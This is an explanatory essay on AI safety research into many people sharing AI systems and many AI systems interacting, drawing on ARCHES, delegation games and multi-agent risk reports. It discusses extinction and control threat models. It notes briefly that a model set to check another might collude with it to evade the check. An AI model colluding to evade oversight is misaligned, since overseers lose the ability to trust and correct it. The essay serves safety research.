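# Many people delegating to AI systems and AI systems interacting with each other: two problems in the 2025 multi-agent risk literature

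## What is the difference between many people delegating and many AI systems interacting?

When one person gives one task to one AI system, the obvious worry is whether the system will do what that person wants. Adding more people or more systems raises two separate problems. In the multi-principal problem, several people share a system and may want different things from it, so somebody has to decide what the system should do and who may instruct or stop it. In AI-to-AI interaction, several systems working in the same place affect and respond to one another, and the result can be bad even when each system does its own job well. The label "multi-agent" tends to cover both problems, partly because they so often occur together.

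### Principals, agents and delegation

In economics, a principal is a person, group or institution on whose behalf an agent acts, as an estate agent acts for a seller. Here the agent is an AI system that acts with some autonomy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "AI agent" for the more autonomous, self-sufficient and goal-directed systems, but acknowledges that the line between an "AI agent" and an "AI system" is not always clear. People delegate when they hand a task, or the responsibility for it, to one or more AI systems. An agent is aligned with its principal when it acts according to the principal's preferences.

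An agent's principal may not be the person it is talking to. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) gives the example of Pine AI, a service that handles phone disputes for its customers, such as negotiating a bill or cancelling a subscription. The customer is the principal, and the other company's representative on the phone is a counterparty. An agent that tried to please that representative would fail at its job. Counting the people in a conversation therefore does not give the number of principals.

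### Four kinds of delegation

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) examines how technical AI research might reduce the risk of human extinction. The report classifies delegation by how many human stakeholders hand over a task and how many AI systems take it on. The number of humans comes first in its notation, so "multi/single" means several people delegating to one system.

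| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One person or unified institution** | single/single: a customer and the assistant that disputes her phone bill | single/multi: a firm and its team of agents |
| **Several people or institutions** | multi/single: a committee that shares one system | multi/multi: many households, each with its own agent |

AI-to-AI interaction requires several AI systems but only one principal. A firm might split a job among several agents because parts of it have to happen at the same time in different places, because a single agent would face an intractable problem, or so that the others can carry on when one breaks down. These agents all serve the firm, but they can still interfere with each other. Two might rewrite the same file, or each might wait for the other to order a part. Critch and Krueger considered larger cases, in which many machines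 serving one person or institution coordinate badly and together produce pollution or use far too much energy. None of these cases involves disagreement about what the principal wants.

Whether AI machinery counts as one system or several is a matter of degree. Critch and Krueger propose a rough test they call operational separation, in which each unit has fast, dense connections among its own sensors, processors and actuators, but comparatively limited connections to other units. Delivery robots that exchange short messages easily pass this test. A single model running across a rack of tightly linked chips presumably does not, although it may sometimes help to view the same machinery both as one system and as several.

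The committee is the reverse case. It has the multi-principal problem in its pure form, since there is no second machine for the first one to interact with. Ordinary consumers had a mild version of this arrangement for a while. OpenAI let users of its chatbot ChatGPT send up to twenty people a link to join one conversation, and suggested the feature for group decisions such as finding a restaurant to fit everyone's tastes. (Since 9 July 2026, according to OpenAI, nobody can create or join a new group chat.)

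Workplaces produce sharper disagreements. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built test cases in which one assistant serves several coworkers. In one, a chief executive tells the assistant to halt development of a new model and draft a company-wide announcement, while an engineer tells it to continue development and post updates to a personal blog. In another, the assistant controls access to a salary database that the director of human resources may consult and an engineer may not. In a scheduling task, the assistant has to find a meeting time for people who do not reveal all their constraints at once.

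Yang and colleagues ran these tests on 26 language models. The models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' wishes conflicted, and they revealed more private information as conversations went on. The researchers argue that this is partly because developers train models on a format with a single slot for "the user". When several people write in, the software has to combine their requests in that slot, and the model has no built-in way to tell who made which request.

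In these tests, the researchers fixed in advance whose instructions take priority and who may see what, then measured whether a model complied. The harder part of the multi-principal problem seems to be deciding which rule a group of people should adopt when no organisation chart settles it, and Yang and colleagues leave the general question of how to weigh people's preferences to future work. Their results still show that having several principals can cause problems even when there is only one AI system.

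The last cell has many people and many AI systems. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives the examples of personal assistants that try to schedule a meeting for their respective owners and self-driving cars that share a road. Hammond and colleagues offer a low-stakes case in which an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. One household with such an assistant would be a nuisance to restaurants, but if every household had one, nobody could find a table.

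### When an institution counts as one

The table depends on how one counts, and humans are harder to count. Critch and Krueger count one person as a single stakeholder. They also count an institution as a single stakeholder if it is internally aligned and organised well enough for an AI system to model it as a single human. They do not say how much alignment or organisation is enough. When and how to treat an institution as one stakeholder remains, they write, "an open research question".

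A small firm with one owner and a settled chain of command probably counts as a single stakeholder, while a coalition government in the middle of a budget dispute probably does not. Many cases fall in between, including the chief executive and the engineer. If the chief executive's word always prevails, one could model the company as a single stakeholder with an internal ranking, which would put the case in the single/single cell. Yang and colleagues instead treat each employee as an independent principal with their own aims and secrets. Both readings are defensible, and ARCHES has no rule for choosing between them.

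The number of parties delegating can also change over time. Critch and Krueger describe the creators of a powerful system who worked as a unit until the system succeeded, then fell out over how to use it, perhaps because they had never expected to face the question. The case changes from single/single to multi/single, although the system is the same. Appointing a spokesperson does not necessarily help, because a system that takes instructions from a committee's delegate may still need a model of the whole committee, including how much authority each member has, to work out what the delegate means.

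Hammond and colleagues allow a principal to be a group, which is convenient because firms and states do deploy AI systems. But writing "the principal" in the singular hides any disagreement within the group. The same is true of the households in the table, some of which include two adults who disagree about money.

### Three ways for agents to fail

The problems that arise between AI agents need their own vocabulary, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* supplies one. This 2025 paper, which has more than forty authors, was the first technical report of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research in this area. It classifies the risks that emerge, become much harder to handle, or change in kind when advanced AI agents interact, and it distinguishes three failure modes.

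Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together. For example, two cars making way for an ambulance may block it by pulling over to different sides. Conflict has a broader meaning here than in everyday use. It is any outcome among agents with different but overlapping goals that could be better for some of them without being worse for the others. Collusion is unwanted cooperation between agents, such as the pricing agents of rival shops.

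These definitions depend on the agents' goals and on whether cooperation is welcome, not on how many people the agents serve. Hammond and colleagues think that miscoordination is perhaps most likely where a single principal deploys several agents on one task. Collusion can also occur with a single principal, for example when a developer has one model check another and the two cooperate to evade the check. In practice, however, conflict between agents will often stem from disagreement between people, because agents that faithfully serve people with different goals will have different goals themselves.

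### Why the two are easy to confuse

Sourbut and colleagues give an example in which two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car with the road to itself scores 6 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. If both cars choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's score to 3 on the motorway or 0 on the beachfront. The motorway is therefore the better choice whether the other car is on the motorway (3 rather than 2) or the beachfront (6 rather than 0), so both cars take it and each scores 3. If they had taken turns using the motorway, each would have averaged 4.

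These scores may not match what the passengers want. A car that takes the motorway when its passenger would rather see the sea has failed that passenger, whatever the other car does. If the scores do match, the congested motorway is a case of conflict as defined above, because both passengers could do better. Better communication between the cars might solve this problem.

Now suppose the cars settle into a different pattern, in which the first always takes the motorway and the second always takes the beachfront, for scores of 6 and 2. Neither passenger can gain unless the other loses, so economists would call the outcome Pareto-efficient, and by the definition no conflict remains. The second passenger may still object that the two should alternate, or that she should have the motorway every morning because she is a surgeon on call. Her objection is about what the two people are entitled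 to, and the cars could coordinate flawlessly without resolving it.

The multi/multi cell contains both problems, often in the same event. This is easy to miss when every person has exactly one agent, as Sourbut and colleagues assume for simplicity. The number of people and the number of agents then rise together, and a dispute between passengers shows up on the road as a clash between their cars.

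The existing terms don't separate the two problems cleanly. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) contrasts "vertical" coordination problems, which have one clear principal and belong to alignment, with "horizontal" ones, which have several principals whose preferences should all count. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't clearly cover the firm with its team of agents, which has one clear principal but whose problems arise between the AI systems. The word "agent" is also used inconsistently. Critch and Krueger count at least four agents in an example with two self-driving cars, because they include the passengers. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes how other scholars frame the alignment of AI with human values as itself a multi-agent coordination problem. On that usage, one woman and her AI assistant are already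 a multi-agent system, so the term "multi-agent" indicates very little about how many principals there are.

The difference affects what researchers choose to study. Critch and Krueger gave the multi/single cell its own chapter. Hammond and colleagues leave out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, and on a plain reading that rule excludes a committee that disagrees over one assistant. It is unclear whether researchers lost sight of the multi-principal problem between 2020 and 2025 because they had merged it with AI-to-AI interaction, or whether they set it aside knowingly. Others may also have kept working on it under different names, such as pluralistic alignment, the effort to build AI systems that respect the differing values of many people.

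## What did ARCHES ask about many people delegating to AI systems?

By 2020, researchers worried about catastrophic risks from AI had written several technical agendas, and most of their work concerned a single system serving a single person or organisation. Critch and Krueger compared their report, ARCHES, with five of these agendas and noted that four did not directly address systems with more than one stakeholder. Nine of the 29 research directions in ARCHES involve several people or institutions delegating to AI.

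To explain how AI could lead to extinction, Critch and Krueger introduce the term "prepotent". An AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change even by unanimous agreement. Such a technology would not have to be smarter than people in every respect. They argue that it would probably leave the planet unfit for humans unless its developers had taken great care, because people can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. Much of ARCHES therefore deals with how people can understand, direct and stop AI systems before that happens.

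### Comprehension, instruction and control

Critch and Krueger name three abilities that people need when they delegate to AI. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is telling the system what to do, through code, training data, typed requests or some other channel. Control is keeping or regaining command of a situation when comprehension and instruction have failed, for example by shutting the system down or taking it apart.

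Critch and Krueger compare delegating to an AI system with a chief executive, Alice, delegating to her employee Bob. Alice has to know roughly what Bob can do and explain what she wants in terms he will understand. She also needs to be able to cancel his computer access or fire him if he behaves erratically. Critch and Krueger keep control separate from instruction because a command to shut a system down has to override all others. They define comprehension, instruction and control as human abilities, so they don't have to decide whether an AI system has goals or beliefs, and responsibility stays with the people who delegate.

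Delegation gets more complicated when several people share an AI system. A committee can understand its system well but not agree on what to tell it to do. A shutdown switch is also of little use until the committee has decided who may press it.

Critch and Krueger organise their report around delegation rather than alignment because "alignment" does not extend easily to these cases. They think it is at least somewhat clear what it means for one system to be aligned with one person. It is considerably less clear for a system with several stakeholders, such as the committee's, because the committee has to ask whose preferences count. With several systems, such as the firm's team of agents, it is also unclear whether each one should be aligned with its own stakeholders or whether the group as a whole should be.

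ARCHES avoids part of this difficulty by defining misalignment instead. It calls a prepotent system misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment. People who disagree about nearly everything else can agree that this would be bad. But the definition covers only extreme outcomes, so it doesn't help with smaller conflicts, such as when two passengers both want to use the motorway.

### The multiplicity thesis

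Critch and Krueger agree that one person delegating to one system is the simplest prerequisite for everything else, which could be a reason for researchers to start there. But they doubt that the simple case would last long.

Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis holds that soon after people learn to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, incentives will likely exist for more stakeholders to seek a share of control, for more such systems to appear, or for both. Suppose a laboratory builds a powerful system that reliably does what the laboratory wants. Outsiders will want to own the system or share control of it because it can affect them, and the founders may disagree about how to use it. The laboratory can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups that have seen what the system can do will have commercial and intellectual reasons to build their own.

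This is a fairly cautious claim, since people can resist incentives. The four pathways also create different problems. If a government demands a say in how the laboratory uses its system, there is a multi-principal problem even though there is only one machine. A laboratory that runs many copies for its own purposes creates AI-to-AI interaction under a single principal. Selling copies produces both problems, because each buyer has their own aims and their own copy. That is probably the most ordinary of the four pathways, and it helps explain why people tend to picture the two problems together when they imagine the future of AI.

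### Could people coordinate without new technology?

The main objection to preparing for multi/multi delegation in advance is that people already know how to coordinate. Once each institution can delegate safely to its own AI, governments and firms could use treaties, laws and standards to prevent anyone from deploying a prepotent system, or to ensure that any such system was safe. Critch and Krueger call this the optimistic view and offer some good evidence for it. Countries agreed to ban the production of CFCs in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, only 14 years after scientists discovered that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. The Internet Engineering Task Force has managed the internet's basic protocols without a formal hierarchy.

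Critch and Krueger's pessimistic view draws on cases in which technology outpaced the people using it. The trading algorithms of competing investors together caused the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, one of the most dramatic events in the history of financial markets. In the First World War, commanders' tactics lagged behind the machine gun and mustard gas. Critch and Krueger also imagine that, ten years from now, half of all people can suddenly think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might flourish, but if the industries that sped up most were polluting ones, they could wreck the environment very quickly. Some people might also use the upheaval to seize power. Giving everyone a powerful AI system could be similarly destabilising.

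Critch and Krueger do not try to determine whether the optimists or the pessimists are right. In reply to the optimists, they argue that pessimism is most useful when it leads people to prevent what they fear, so it is wise to solve the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before the world is unstable enough to need the solutions. They present this as a value judgement rather than a prediction.

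This reply seems only partly satisfying. It is a good reason to do some of this research, but it doesn't establish how much to do, or whether the same effort would achieve more if it went into treaties and institutions. ARCHES does not rank its research directions, by design. The historical cases don't settle the question either, because diplomats had years to deal with CFCs, and it is unclear whether they would have years to deal with a powerful AI system.

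### Research benefits and deployment benefits

Critch and Krueger have a more specific reason for not leaving multi/multi delegation until last. They expect research on how one person can delegate to one system to help researchers understand the larger cases, but companies also turn research into products. If a breakthrough leads developers to release several systems, each for a different customer, a multi/multi situation exists immediately. The developers will not have designed for how those customers and systems affect each other.

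ARCHES therefore distinguishes research benefits from deployment benefits. Progress on single/single delegation can help later research but still do harm if companies deploy the results too early. The assistant that reserves every table in town is a small example, because serving each household better worsens the shortage for all of them.

People usually correct a premature release by learning from what went wrong, but nobody could do this after an error that caused human extinction. The argument is therefore much stronger for very powerful systems than for systems that book restaurants, because restaurants would presumably change their rules.

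In describing the scenario, Critch and Krueger write of interaction effects between "the multiple humans and systems" without saying whether the trouble would arise among the customers, among their systems or both.

### Four objectives for shared oversight

Critch and Krueger set out four objectives for research on multiple stakeholders. The most general is to make collaborative governance easier, meaning that governments, companies and other groups would exchange reliable information and commitments when they oversee AI. For example, several institutions might use AI to distribute electricity, study patients' health records, or teach children values that their parents dispute. By overseeing the technology together, they could represent more points of view, pool their knowledge, and give more weight to goals they all share, such as survival.

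Collaboration also has drawbacks. Institutions that depend on each other can fail together, and their operations can become entangled in unexpected ways. The people in them can collude against the public or talk each other into a comfortable consensus. Critch and Krueger don't claim to know when the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. They suggest studying organisations that have run hazardous technology for long periods with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and nuclear-powered aircraft carriers.

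Another objective is to avoid races. If a powerful system can serve only one party, everyone who wants a say has a reason to build one first and to cut corners on safety. A system that took account of several parties' beliefs and values would weaken this motive. However, companies would have to share control in a way that complied with antitrust law.

Critch and Krueger also want shared governance to restrain what they call idiosyncratic risk-taking. One group might accept some risk of extinction to advance a political programme it cares deeply about. A second group with no interest in that programme would bear the same risk without gaining anything it wants. If both groups govern the system, two parties with control over it have a reason to protect the public. Shared governance might not work if each group assumes that the other is taking care of safety. One suggestion is to give every member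 of a diverse committee the authority to start a shutdown.

The last objective is to build "existential safety systems", which are organisations of people, automated tools or both whose main purpose is to protect the public from risks on this scale. Such an organisation might watch for dangerous manufacturing capabilities, warn of conflicts, or order powerful automated systems to shut down. It could do great harm if the wrong people controlled it, so many countries would insist on a role in running it, and it might never be built if they could not agree on terms.

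All four objectives are mostly about relations among people and institutions. AI systems appear mainly as things to govern, and only occasionally as parties that might conflict with each other.

### Several people with one system

Directions 21 to 25 concern several stakeholders who share one system. Direction 21 is privacy for operating committees. A committee member who suspects that the system is misaligned may hesitate to propose shutting it down, because the other members might refuse and the system might find out and make a later shutdown harder. Critch and Krueger suggest adapting methods from fairness research, which prevent a model from using certain information in its decisions, so that the system ignores the committee's private discussions even if it comes across them. But they note that a system that never acts on leaked information gives no sign of a leak, and that anyone who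 later disabled the safeguard could use the secrets the system had accumulated.

Direction 22 takes almost the opposite approach, having the system model the committee's deliberations so that it can fill in details the members would have settled in a longer meeting, or anticipate that one of them is thinking of leaving to build a rival system. Researchers could start with an existing model of how several AI agents interact, adjust it to fit the committee's observed behaviour, and use it to predict what the committee will do. The same model would make the committee easier to manipulate. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that this direction conflicts with committee privacy and leave reconciling the two as a further problem.

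Direction 23, moderating belief disagreements, is about helping stakeholders who disagree about facts. For example, some people invited to a workshop will come only if the organiser holds it at a beautiful, secluded venue. Others would like the venue but wrongly believe it is hard to reach by car. The organiser can satisfy everyone by correcting the mistake. In a more consequential case, two AI developers might each think their own approach is safer and more likely to succeed. If a trusted moderator helped them agree on who would probably win a race, they could join forces and give the likely winner slightly more influence.

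In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two ideal Bayesian reasoners with the same prior beliefs and common knowledge of each other's conclusions must reach the same conclusion. Scott Aaronson later showed how such reasoners can come within a margin ε of agreement by exchanging about 1/ε² bits, so halving the margin takes roughly four times as much communication. Members of real committees are not ideal reasoners and often start from different assumptions, so these results are encouraging at best. A moderator who pushed too hard for agreement could also leave a group united around a false belief.

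Direction 24, resolving planning disagreements, is about finding a plan that everyone can accept even when neither their beliefs nor their values converge. Companies do something similar with standard bylaws, which let directors agree at the outset on what will happen if they later disagree. Critch and Krueger suggest that a system could weight each person's preferences, plan around differences in belief, and reward people for being honest about both, perhaps by letting them confide in it privately. This direction comes closest to the central question of the multi-principal problem, but they leave much of that question unanswered because they do not say who should set the weights. They also worry that people who can get an acceptable plan without settling the facts may lose the habit of finding out what is true.

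Direction 25, shareable execution control, would give each stakeholder power over some part of a system's operation. The simplest version is a computer that runs only after several people have entered their passwords. Two institutes that distrusted each other could each grant the other partial control over how they use a new technology. It may be best for some systems to require everyone's consent for a shutdown, and for others to let any stakeholder order one. If stakeholders ordered shutdowns too freely, the shared system would be useless. If society depended heavily on the system, someone malicious could use the threat of a shutdown as a weapon.

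### Several people with several systems

The remaining directions fall under multi/multi delegation. Direction 26, capacity oversight criteria, would help outsiders understand what a developer is doing with an AI system that the outsiders do not own. Researchers would work out how much computing power, data or other capacity a group needs to build a prepotent system. Governments could then require groups above some threshold to register and submit to audits, much as certain American farm regulations apply only above a given level of production or fuel storage. Critch and Krueger expect many developers to keep their capacity just below any published threshold. Malicious groups could also use the published threshold to learn what they need to acquire.

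In Direction 27, social contract learning, AI systems would learn to respect the unwritten terms on which people and institutions deal with one another. In one example, Alice of Alphacorp offers to have her company buy widgets from Bob's company, Betacorp, at an exorbitant price. Betacorp would profit, but Bob refuses because Alice is betraying her employer. An AI system bargaining for Betacorp would need some version of Bob's scruples. Self-driving cars are a more practical example. Each car has to protect its passenger well enough to keep her as a customer while respecting other vehicles, and manufacturers have to ensure their cars don't collectively cause traffic jams.

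Direction 28, reimplementation security, is meant to stop one stakeholder from altering a system in ways that endanger everyone else. Possible methods include disguising a program's code and monitoring access to the hardware needed to reverse-engineer it. These methods could also prevent people from repairing a system that had gone wrong.

Direction 29, human-compatible equilibria, concerns roles in which nobody has much incentive to replace a person with software. Critch and Krueger describe another Alice, who runs a small business and writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire firms that design web pages to rank highly in search results. To keep up, she hands over the blog's layout, then its headlines, and eventually the writing, until she has no part in the blog even though nobody forced her out.

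The formal definition of a human-compatible equilibrium comes from games in which each player submits a computer program to play for her. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player, after seeing the other's program, has a reason to replace her own. Let H be a person, P a program that models how she makes decisions, and Q an AI system. H, P and Q form a human-compatible equilibrium if P and Q are in equilibrium and P's play against Q is an excellent predictor of how H would play against Q. How much this should reassure H depends on how far P can be trusted as a model of her.

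She might lose her place because she is slower than software or makes worse decisions. She also cannot let others inspect her mind, whereas programs that can read each other's code can sometimes cooperate when they would otherwise have reason to betray each other, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An economy that relied on this kind of trust might exclude people, so Critch and Krueger connect this research direction to economic displacement and human enfeeblement, two of the risks on their list.

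### Where the two problems mix

Critch and Krueger sort their research directions by the number of stakeholders and AI systems. Sorting them by the relationships that cause the difficulty produces different groups, although some placements are debatable.

| Direction | Category in ARCHES | Relations mainly at issue |
|---|---|---|
| 21. Privacy for operating committees | multi/single | Among people, with the system as a possible eavesdropper |
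| 22. Modelling committee deliberation | multi/single | Among people |
| 23. Moderating belief disagreements | multi/single | Among people |
| 24. Resolving planning disagreements | multi/single | Among people |
| 25. Shareable execution control | multi/single | Among people |
| 26. Capacity oversight criteria | multi/multi | Among people, chiefly developers and outsiders |
| 27. Social contract learning | multi/multi | Both |
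| 28. Reimplementation security | multi/multi | Both, since one owner's changes can upset how the systems interact |
| 29. Human-compatible equilibria | multi/multi | Both, since people compete and cooperate with AI systems |

None of the nine directions is solely about relations among AI systems. ARCHES covers most of that topic in its chapter on single/multi delegation. Direction 13, on rigorous coordination models, would extend the mathematics of a single decision-maker to several systems that pursue one goal, and would explicitly model the messages they exchange and the norms that constrain each of them. It belongs with AI-to-AI interaction because there is no disagreement about the goal. But Critch and Krueger propose reusing some of these models in Direction 22 to represent a committee of humans with closely aligned goals.

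Direction 15 aims to classify and detect relationships among AI systems, such as cooperation and competition. One of its examples is a war between AI systems built by development teams that are themselves at war. These teams are separate principals, but the direction appears under single/multi delegation because ARCHES covers a direction relevant to several categories under the earliest one and leaves readers to infer the rest. This avoids repetition, but it makes a direction's chapter an unreliable guide to how many principals the direction involves. Direction 29 has the opposite mismatch, appearing in the last chapter although its formal definition needs only one human and one AI system.

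### Critch's later arguments

Critch and Krueger declined to rank areas of research in ARCHES, but Critch did so in November 2020. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) gave each of ten existing fields a score out of ten for how much he thought it helped existential safety. He also added a category that ARCHES lacked, "zero/multi", for several AI systems with no human stakeholder. In it he put multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which researchers train several agents to interact by rewarding them for good results, and gave it 2. He classed computational social choice, which studies algorithms for group decisions, as multi/single and gave it 7. He classed accountability in machine learning as multi/multi and gave it 8.

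Critch calls these scores entirely subjective, and they don't simply rise with the number of people. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is single/single and also scored 8. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a low score because he expected companies to use it mostly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. He thought the most promising work would teach separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, which might prevent destructive conflicts, but even this could help machines cooperate in ways that excluded people. The post separates the multi-principal problem from AI-to-AI interaction, and Critch considered work on group decisions considerably more valuable.

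Critch also thought that companies can easily dismiss a public demand, for example that AI should be fair, when nobody knows how to meet it. If computer scientists had already published workable methods, he reasoned, companies would have a weaker excuse and a law would be easier to pass. He regarded research on social choice as preparation for a demand that had not yet fully developed.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a sharper form of the optimists' objection in a comment on Critch's post. He argued that people already form firms and governments, which could use aligned AI much as an individual would, and that AI systems that each represent one person could also deal with one another in markets and democracies. Christiano agreed that important problems would remain, but thought the best remedy was often to improve the institutions directly, and he doubted that computer scientists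 were the best people to do it.

Critch replied that giving everyone a loyal and capable assistant lets each person do more without making society healthier, and might even hasten a disaster. He wanted systems that fit into society because other people can see how they work and that they are beneficial and fair. Otherwise he expected people to fight over what each other's systems were doing. By then he thought the most likely source of an existential failure was problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

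The disagreement seems to be about speed. If aligned AI helps people repair their institutions about as fast as it strains them, Christiano's approach may be enough. Critch had argued that events would move too quickly for people to monitor, and that society would need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account. Neither had much evidence about which would happen. Another commenter, Daniel Filan, accepted that a company would probably be safer if more people could make demands of it, but argued that the structure of governance matters more than the number of people taking part. For example, regulators can end up protecting established firms from competitors. His argument is a fair warning about the hope in ARCHES that involving a second group would make everyone more careful.

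The 2020 post contained no concrete account of how such a failure could lead to extinction. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) offered several stories in which AI leads to human extinction but no single person, organisation or machine is the cause. In some of them, automated companies trade with each other until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. He attributed these outcomes to processes, such as competitive pressure to produce, that continue in much the same way whichever agents carry them out. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, said that roles and market structure explain the outcome better than the behaviour of particular firms does.

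One difficulty with these stories is that a company aligned with its shareholders could automate just as thoroughly and compete just as well, so it is not obvious when the company would start using its resources against their interests. If the stories are plausible, the failure in them is that the people affected lack a way to decide together that production should slow down, rather than miscoordination among the companies' systems, which work together very effectively.

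They would also have trouble finding anyone to hold responsible. Critch and Krueger had already described a small version of this problem. One group deploys a powerful system that lacks a key ability, and the system acquires that ability from an algorithm that another group publishes. The system becomes prepotent, but neither group built the prepotent system alone. In 2023 Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a taxonomy of AI risks based on accountability.

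## Can the two problems be separated formally?

Suppose Ana and Ben irrigate their farms from the same reservoir. Each has an AI agent that runs a pump and faithfully tries to get its owner as much water as possible. If both agents pump hard, they drain the reservoir long before harvest. The table gives the units of water each farm gets over the season, with Ana's first.

| | Ben's agent holds back | Ben's agent pumps |
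|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ana's agent pumps** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ana's agent does better by pumping, regardless of what Ben's agent does. It gets 5 units instead of 3 if Ben's agent doesn't pump, and 1 instead of 0 if it does. In game theory, this makes pumping a dominant choice. Ben's agent faces the same payoffs, so both agents pump and each farm gets 1 unit. Although both agents are perfectly aligned, the farms end up with 2 units between them instead of the 6 they could have had.

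Making the agents more loyal would not help, because neither has been disloyal. Ana and Ben agree that 3 units each is better than 1 unit each, but they lack a way for their agents to make a deal and keep it.

### One agent with two owners

Now suppose Ana and Ben replace the pumps with a single agent that divides 10 units of water between them. If they can't agree on a division, Ana can fall back on a well that yields 4 units, while Ben gets nothing. Each values every unit equally.

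Any division of all 10 units is Pareto-efficient. Both prefer a deal to no deal as long as Ana gets more than 4 units and Ben gets something. Many divisions meet both conditions, so the agent needs another rule to choose among them.

An equal split gives 5 units each. The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, instead maximises the product of the two people's gains over their fallbacks. If Ana gets x units, she gains x − 4 and Ben gains 10 − x. The product (x − 4)(10 − x) is greatest when x is 7, so Ana gets 7 units and Ben gets 3. The product is then 9, compared with 5 for the equal split.

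Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. It wastes nothing, treats people in identical positions identically, gives the same answer whatever scale each person uses to measure value, and gives the same answer when an option it did not choose is no longer available. These conditions sound reasonable, but Ben can still object that the rule rewards Ana for owning a well, and that he needs the water more because he doesn't have one. Ana can reply that an equal split makes her only 1 unit better off than walking away, while Ben gains 5.

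No AI systems interact in this case. A more capable agent could carry out either division perfectly, but the multi-principal problem would remain because Ana and Ben have not agreed on which one it should carry out.

### Two agents with one owner

Finally, suppose Ana buys Ben's farm and owns both pumps. The pumps share a pipe that can carry water from only one of them at a time. Each agent has to choose whether to pump in the morning or the evening. If they choose different times, Ana gets 6 units. If they choose the same time, the pipe jams and she gets nothing.

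Both agents have the same goal, and Ana doesn't care which of them takes the mornings. But if the agents can't communicate and each chooses at random, they clash half the time and she gets 3 units on average. This is miscoordination with a single principal. Ana can fix it by assigning the mornings to one agent, and no one has reason to object.

Each problem can therefore occur without the other. It is harder to say whether the two problems remain distinct when several people each have an agent, as in the original reservoir case.

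### Delegation games

Sourbut and colleagues model this situation as a delegation game, which specifies the strategies open to each agent and a payoff function for each agent and each principal. Only the agents choose strategies, but their choices determine the principals' payoffs as well as their own. The same strategies therefore define two games, one scored by what the agents pursue and the other by what the principals want.

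Sourbut and colleagues distinguish problems of control, in which an agent fails to act as its principal would like, from problems of cooperation, in which agents fail to work well together. They divide each into alignment (what the agents prefer) and capability (how well they pursue it). This gives four measures, each from 0 to 1.

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | Individual alignment: how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's | Individual capability: how well an agent responds to what the others do, judged by its own preferences |
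| **Cooperation** | Collective alignment: how similar the agents' preferences are to each other's | Collective capability: how far the agents improve on the worst result of each acting separately |

Different numbers can represent the same preferences. An agent that scores two outcomes 60 and 20 may have the same preferences as a principal who scores them 6 and 2. Sourbut and colleagues therefore shift and rescale every payoff function to a standard size before comparing them. They define individual alignment as 1 minus half the distance between the agent's and principal's rescaled functions, so it is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. In their example of two self-driving cars, the car whose passenger prefers the beachfront road has an individual alignment of 1/3, and the other car has 5/6.

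An agent's individual capability is measured by holding the other agents' choices fixed and finding the best and worst payoffs it could get. Its score is the amount by which its actual payoff exceeds the worst, divided by the difference between the best and the worst. Both pumping agents score 1 because each responds to the other as well as it can.

Collective capability relies on the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The reservoir example has one equilibrium, in which both agents pump and the farms get a total of 2 units out of a possible 6. Given that the agents are individually capable, a collective capability of 0 guarantees only the 2 units, 0.5 guarantees at least 4, and 1 guarantees all 6. The measure does not depend on how the agents reach these totals, which could be through communication, binding commitments, norms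 or institutions.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures are independent, meaning that with any three held fixed, a game exists for every possible value of the fourth. Aligning each agent with its principal therefore doesn't guarantee any level of cooperation. They also construct a version of the reservoir game in which perfectly controlled agents lose almost as much as the game allows.

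Even agents with similar preferences can reach an outcome that is bad for all of them. In the Traveller's Dilemma, an airline has lost two travellers' identical bags and asks each traveller to name a value. It pays both the lower figure, plus a small bonus for whoever named it and minus a small penalty for the other. Each traveller has a reason to claim slightly less than the other, which drives both claims down to the minimum. When there are many possible claims, the travellers' preferences are nearly identical, but they still miss out on nearly all the money they could have received.

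### How much the principals can lose

The main theorem of Sourbut and colleagues limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall short of the best they could have had. Writing L for this shortfall, and simplifying their notation:

L ≤ M + r[(W₀ − Wₑ) + (1 − C)(W* − W₀)] + R

M is the loss from misalignment between agents and their principals, and is zero when every agent is perfectly aligned. W* is the highest average payoff the agents could achieve, W₀ is their average in the worst Nash equilibrium, and Wₑ is the worst they might do allowing for their individual mistakes. C is collective capability, and r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals'. R is a remainder that depends on how the agents weigh one principal against another.

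In the reservoir example, M and R are 0 and r is 1. The agents make no individual mistakes, so W₀ and Wₑ are both 1. W* is 3 and C is 0. The formula therefore limits the loss to 2 units per farm, all of it from the cooperation term. The total limit is 4 units, which is exactly what Ana and Ben lost.

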